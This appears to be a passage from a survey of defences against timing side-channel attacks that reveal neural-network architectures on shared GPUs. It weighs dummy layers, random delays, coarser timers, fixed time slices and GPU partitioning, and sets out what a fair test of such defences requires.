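Dummy work can also make layers look equal. *NeuroPlug* (2024), a study of specialised chips for neural networks, discusses an earlier proposal to add dummy memory accesses until every layer has the same number, and criticises its high overhead. The four convolutions in the earlier ResNet34 example illustrate this overhead. Three have a bound of 2.31 µs and the fourth has 4.82 µs, for a total of 11.75 µs. Padding all four to 4.82 µs would bring the total to 19.28 µs, a slowdown of 64%. An observer could no longer tell the four apart by time, but could still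 count them.

Hiding memory use completely has an even higher overhead. NeuroUnlock cites a figure of about a tenfold slowdown for programs using oblivious RAM, which encrypts and shuffles memory accesses. Oblivious RAM is designed to hide memory patterns, so an observer who only measures time may still learn something.

### Random delays and averaging

Random delays are easier to add than dummy layers, but an observer can often average them away over many runs. Suppose network A takes 6.0 ms and network B takes 6.1 ms. The owner adds a random delay of between 0 and 2 ms to every run, which slows the service by 1 ms on average, or about 17%. The delay has a standard deviation of 0.58 ms, almost six times the difference between the two networks' times. After one run, an observer can tell A from B with at most 52.5% accuracy, little better than guessing.

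If the observer times *n* runs and the delays are independent, the variance of their sum is *n*σ². Taking the average divides the sum by *n*, and so divides its variance by *n*²:

variance of the average = *n*σ² / *n*² = σ² / *n*

standard deviation of the average = σ / √*n*

After 100 runs, the noise in the average is 0.058 ms. After 1,000, it is 0.018 ms, and the observer can tell A from B about 99.7% of the time. If the observer collected 100 times as many runs, the owner would have to make the delays ten times longer to keep the noise in the average the same.

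An observer can do even better here by looking at the fastest run, since a delay can only add time. Any run shorter than 6.1 ms must come from A, and A has a 0.6% chance (0.95<sup>100</sup>) of producing no such run in 100 attempts.

Spreading random delays between kernels doesn't help against someone who measures only the total running time. If a network has 100 kernels and each gets a random delay of up to 2 µs, the delays add 100 µs on average, but their sum has a standard deviation of only 5.8 µs, so the client sees a nearly constant slowdown.

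Averaging fails if an observer gets only one run or cannot tell where each run starts. It also fails if the owner changes the network or its disguise between runs, because the measurements no longer describe the same thing. If the owner adds the same secret delay to every run, the average includes that delay however many runs the observer collects. A service could also hold every reply until exactly 10 ms after the request, so that A and B take the same time. This hides which network is running but slows A by 67%.

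A classifier may not need to average if it can learn to recognise a pattern despite the delays. *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces* (2024) tested this on a processor that inserted up to four random instructions between every two real ones. A neural network learned to find encryption operations in the resulting traces, which then allowed a successful attack. The experiment shows that small random delays don't necessarily hide a repeated operation, though the processor wasn't a GPU and wasn't running a neural network. The closest evidence for neural networks on GPUs is the DeepSniffer test, in which simulated noise changed memory volumes rather than times.

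Some studies measure a defence by how many more observations it forces an attacker to collect. *Hardware/Software Obfuscation against Timing Side-channel Attack on a GPU* (Karimi, Fei and Kaeli, 2020) uses this measure for a design that randomises how a GPU groups memory requests. It reports that one version improved performance by 7% while making the attack harder. The test didn't involve neural networks, and the defence requires new hardware.

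### Coarser timers

An operator can give co-tenants a less precise clock instead of changing the network. Kim and colleagues suggest restricting the GPU function they used for timing or lowering its resolution, and Motta suggests doing the same to the GPU's cycle counter, but neither tested this defence.

How coarse a timer must be to prevent an attack depends on the attack. Time slices last up to about 2 ms, so a timer with steps of 0.1 ms would still distinguish a slice of 1.4 ms from one of 1.9 ms. The same timer would do more against the attack across MIG partitions, where memory reads took only 0.7% longer. Suppose 1,000 reads take 1.000 ms normally and 1.007 ms while another customer launches kernels. The timer would usually show the same value for both. But if the measurements start at random points between ticks, the slower reads will include an extra tick about 7% of the time, which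 the observer can detect by repeating the measurement. Because each measurement is less informative, the observer may not have time to take enough of them before the network moves on to other work.

*NVBleed* (2025), a study of leaks through the connection between NVIDIA GPUs, points out that attackers without access to precise clocks can use timer interrupts or build their own timer. Blocking precise clocks would also inconvenience honest customers, who need them to measure their programs' performance. This defence doesn't affect remote clients or people with antennas, because they have their own clocks.

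### Equal time slices

The time-slice attack works because a program that runs out of work gives up the GPU early. Kim and colleagues propose giving every program slices of the same fixed length, so that an observer always measures the same delay. They suggest setting this up with NVIDIA's software for Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on a cluster, but report no test of it.

The delay stays constant only if the GPU remains reserved for a program's whole slice, even when the program finishes early. If a network uses 0.5 ms of a 2 ms slice, the GPU is idle for the other 75%, wasting much of the capacity that sharing is meant to save. If the scheduler skips customers who have no work, the observer can still see when an inference starts and stops, and so how many slices it took.

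They also suggest changing the maximum slice length when the operator detects an attack. NVIDIA's DRIVE OS already allows three different limits in some settings, depending on a program's priority. An observer set up for one limit would get misleading measurements under another, but could presumably measure the new limit if it stayed the same for long enough. The operator would also have to notice the attack, which is difficult because the observer's task hardly uses the GPU's shared resources and so doesn't produce the signs that existing detectors look for.

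### Separate partitions and separate GPUs

MIG prevents a customer in one partition from measuring the time slices in another, although on the H100 a customer could still detect kernel launches in other partitions. Kim and colleagues add that the operator has to put untrusted customers in separate partitions, because programs in the same partition can still share time slices. MIG also makes the GPU less flexible. If an operator divides a GPU into seven equal partitions and only one customer is active, that customer can't use the other six.

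Giving each customer a whole GPU stops customers from sharing a chip. A customer whose network keeps the GPU busy 30% of the time pays for about 3.3 hours for each hour of use. Customers on separate GPUs may still share main memory or the connections between GPUs, where *NVBleed* measured delays from another customer's traffic. A remote client might get better measurements, because other customers' work no longer adds noise to the reply times. A private GPU also doesn't help a company that gives its compiled model to customers, since they can profile it on their own machines.

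### What a fair test requires

As with compilation, a fair test of these defences should train the attack on defended networks and then test it on new defended networks. If the defence is random, the attacker should see many examples of its choices. If it adds delays, the attacker should repeat the measurement as often as a real observer could. NeuroUnlock came closest to this standard by training on the output of the tool it attacked.

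Trials should also be limited to measurements the attacker could collect. The obfuscation experiments all used profiler data that included memory traffic, and none reports separate results for an attacker who has only timings. They also tested only the recovery of layer sequences, so it isn't known whether a classifier could still pick a disguised ResNet-18 from a list of candidates. Training a classifier on several disguised versions of each candidate would answer this.

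A trial should show that its result holds for more than one compiler and GPU. NeurObfuscator, ReDLock and DNN-Alias all used the TVM compiler. Another compiler might remove an addition of zeros because it has no effect, or merge the two halves of a split convolution. A schedule that misleads an attack on one GPU may be slow or easy to recognise on another. Li and colleagues used two GPUs but ran different networks on each, while both later studies by Ahmadi and colleagues used only an RTX 2080 Ti.

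Finally, researchers should report how much longer the defended network takes to run in total than the fastest undefended version, at the batch sizes the owner would use. Other measures can conflict. With DNN-Alias, computation time fell by 25% on average, while the time for memory reads rose by 13% and for memory writes by 40%. In the same paper's table comparing defences, overall latency is about 1.4 times the original. An owner deciding whether to use the defence needs that overall figure for each network, along with the error of an attacker who has trained against the defence.
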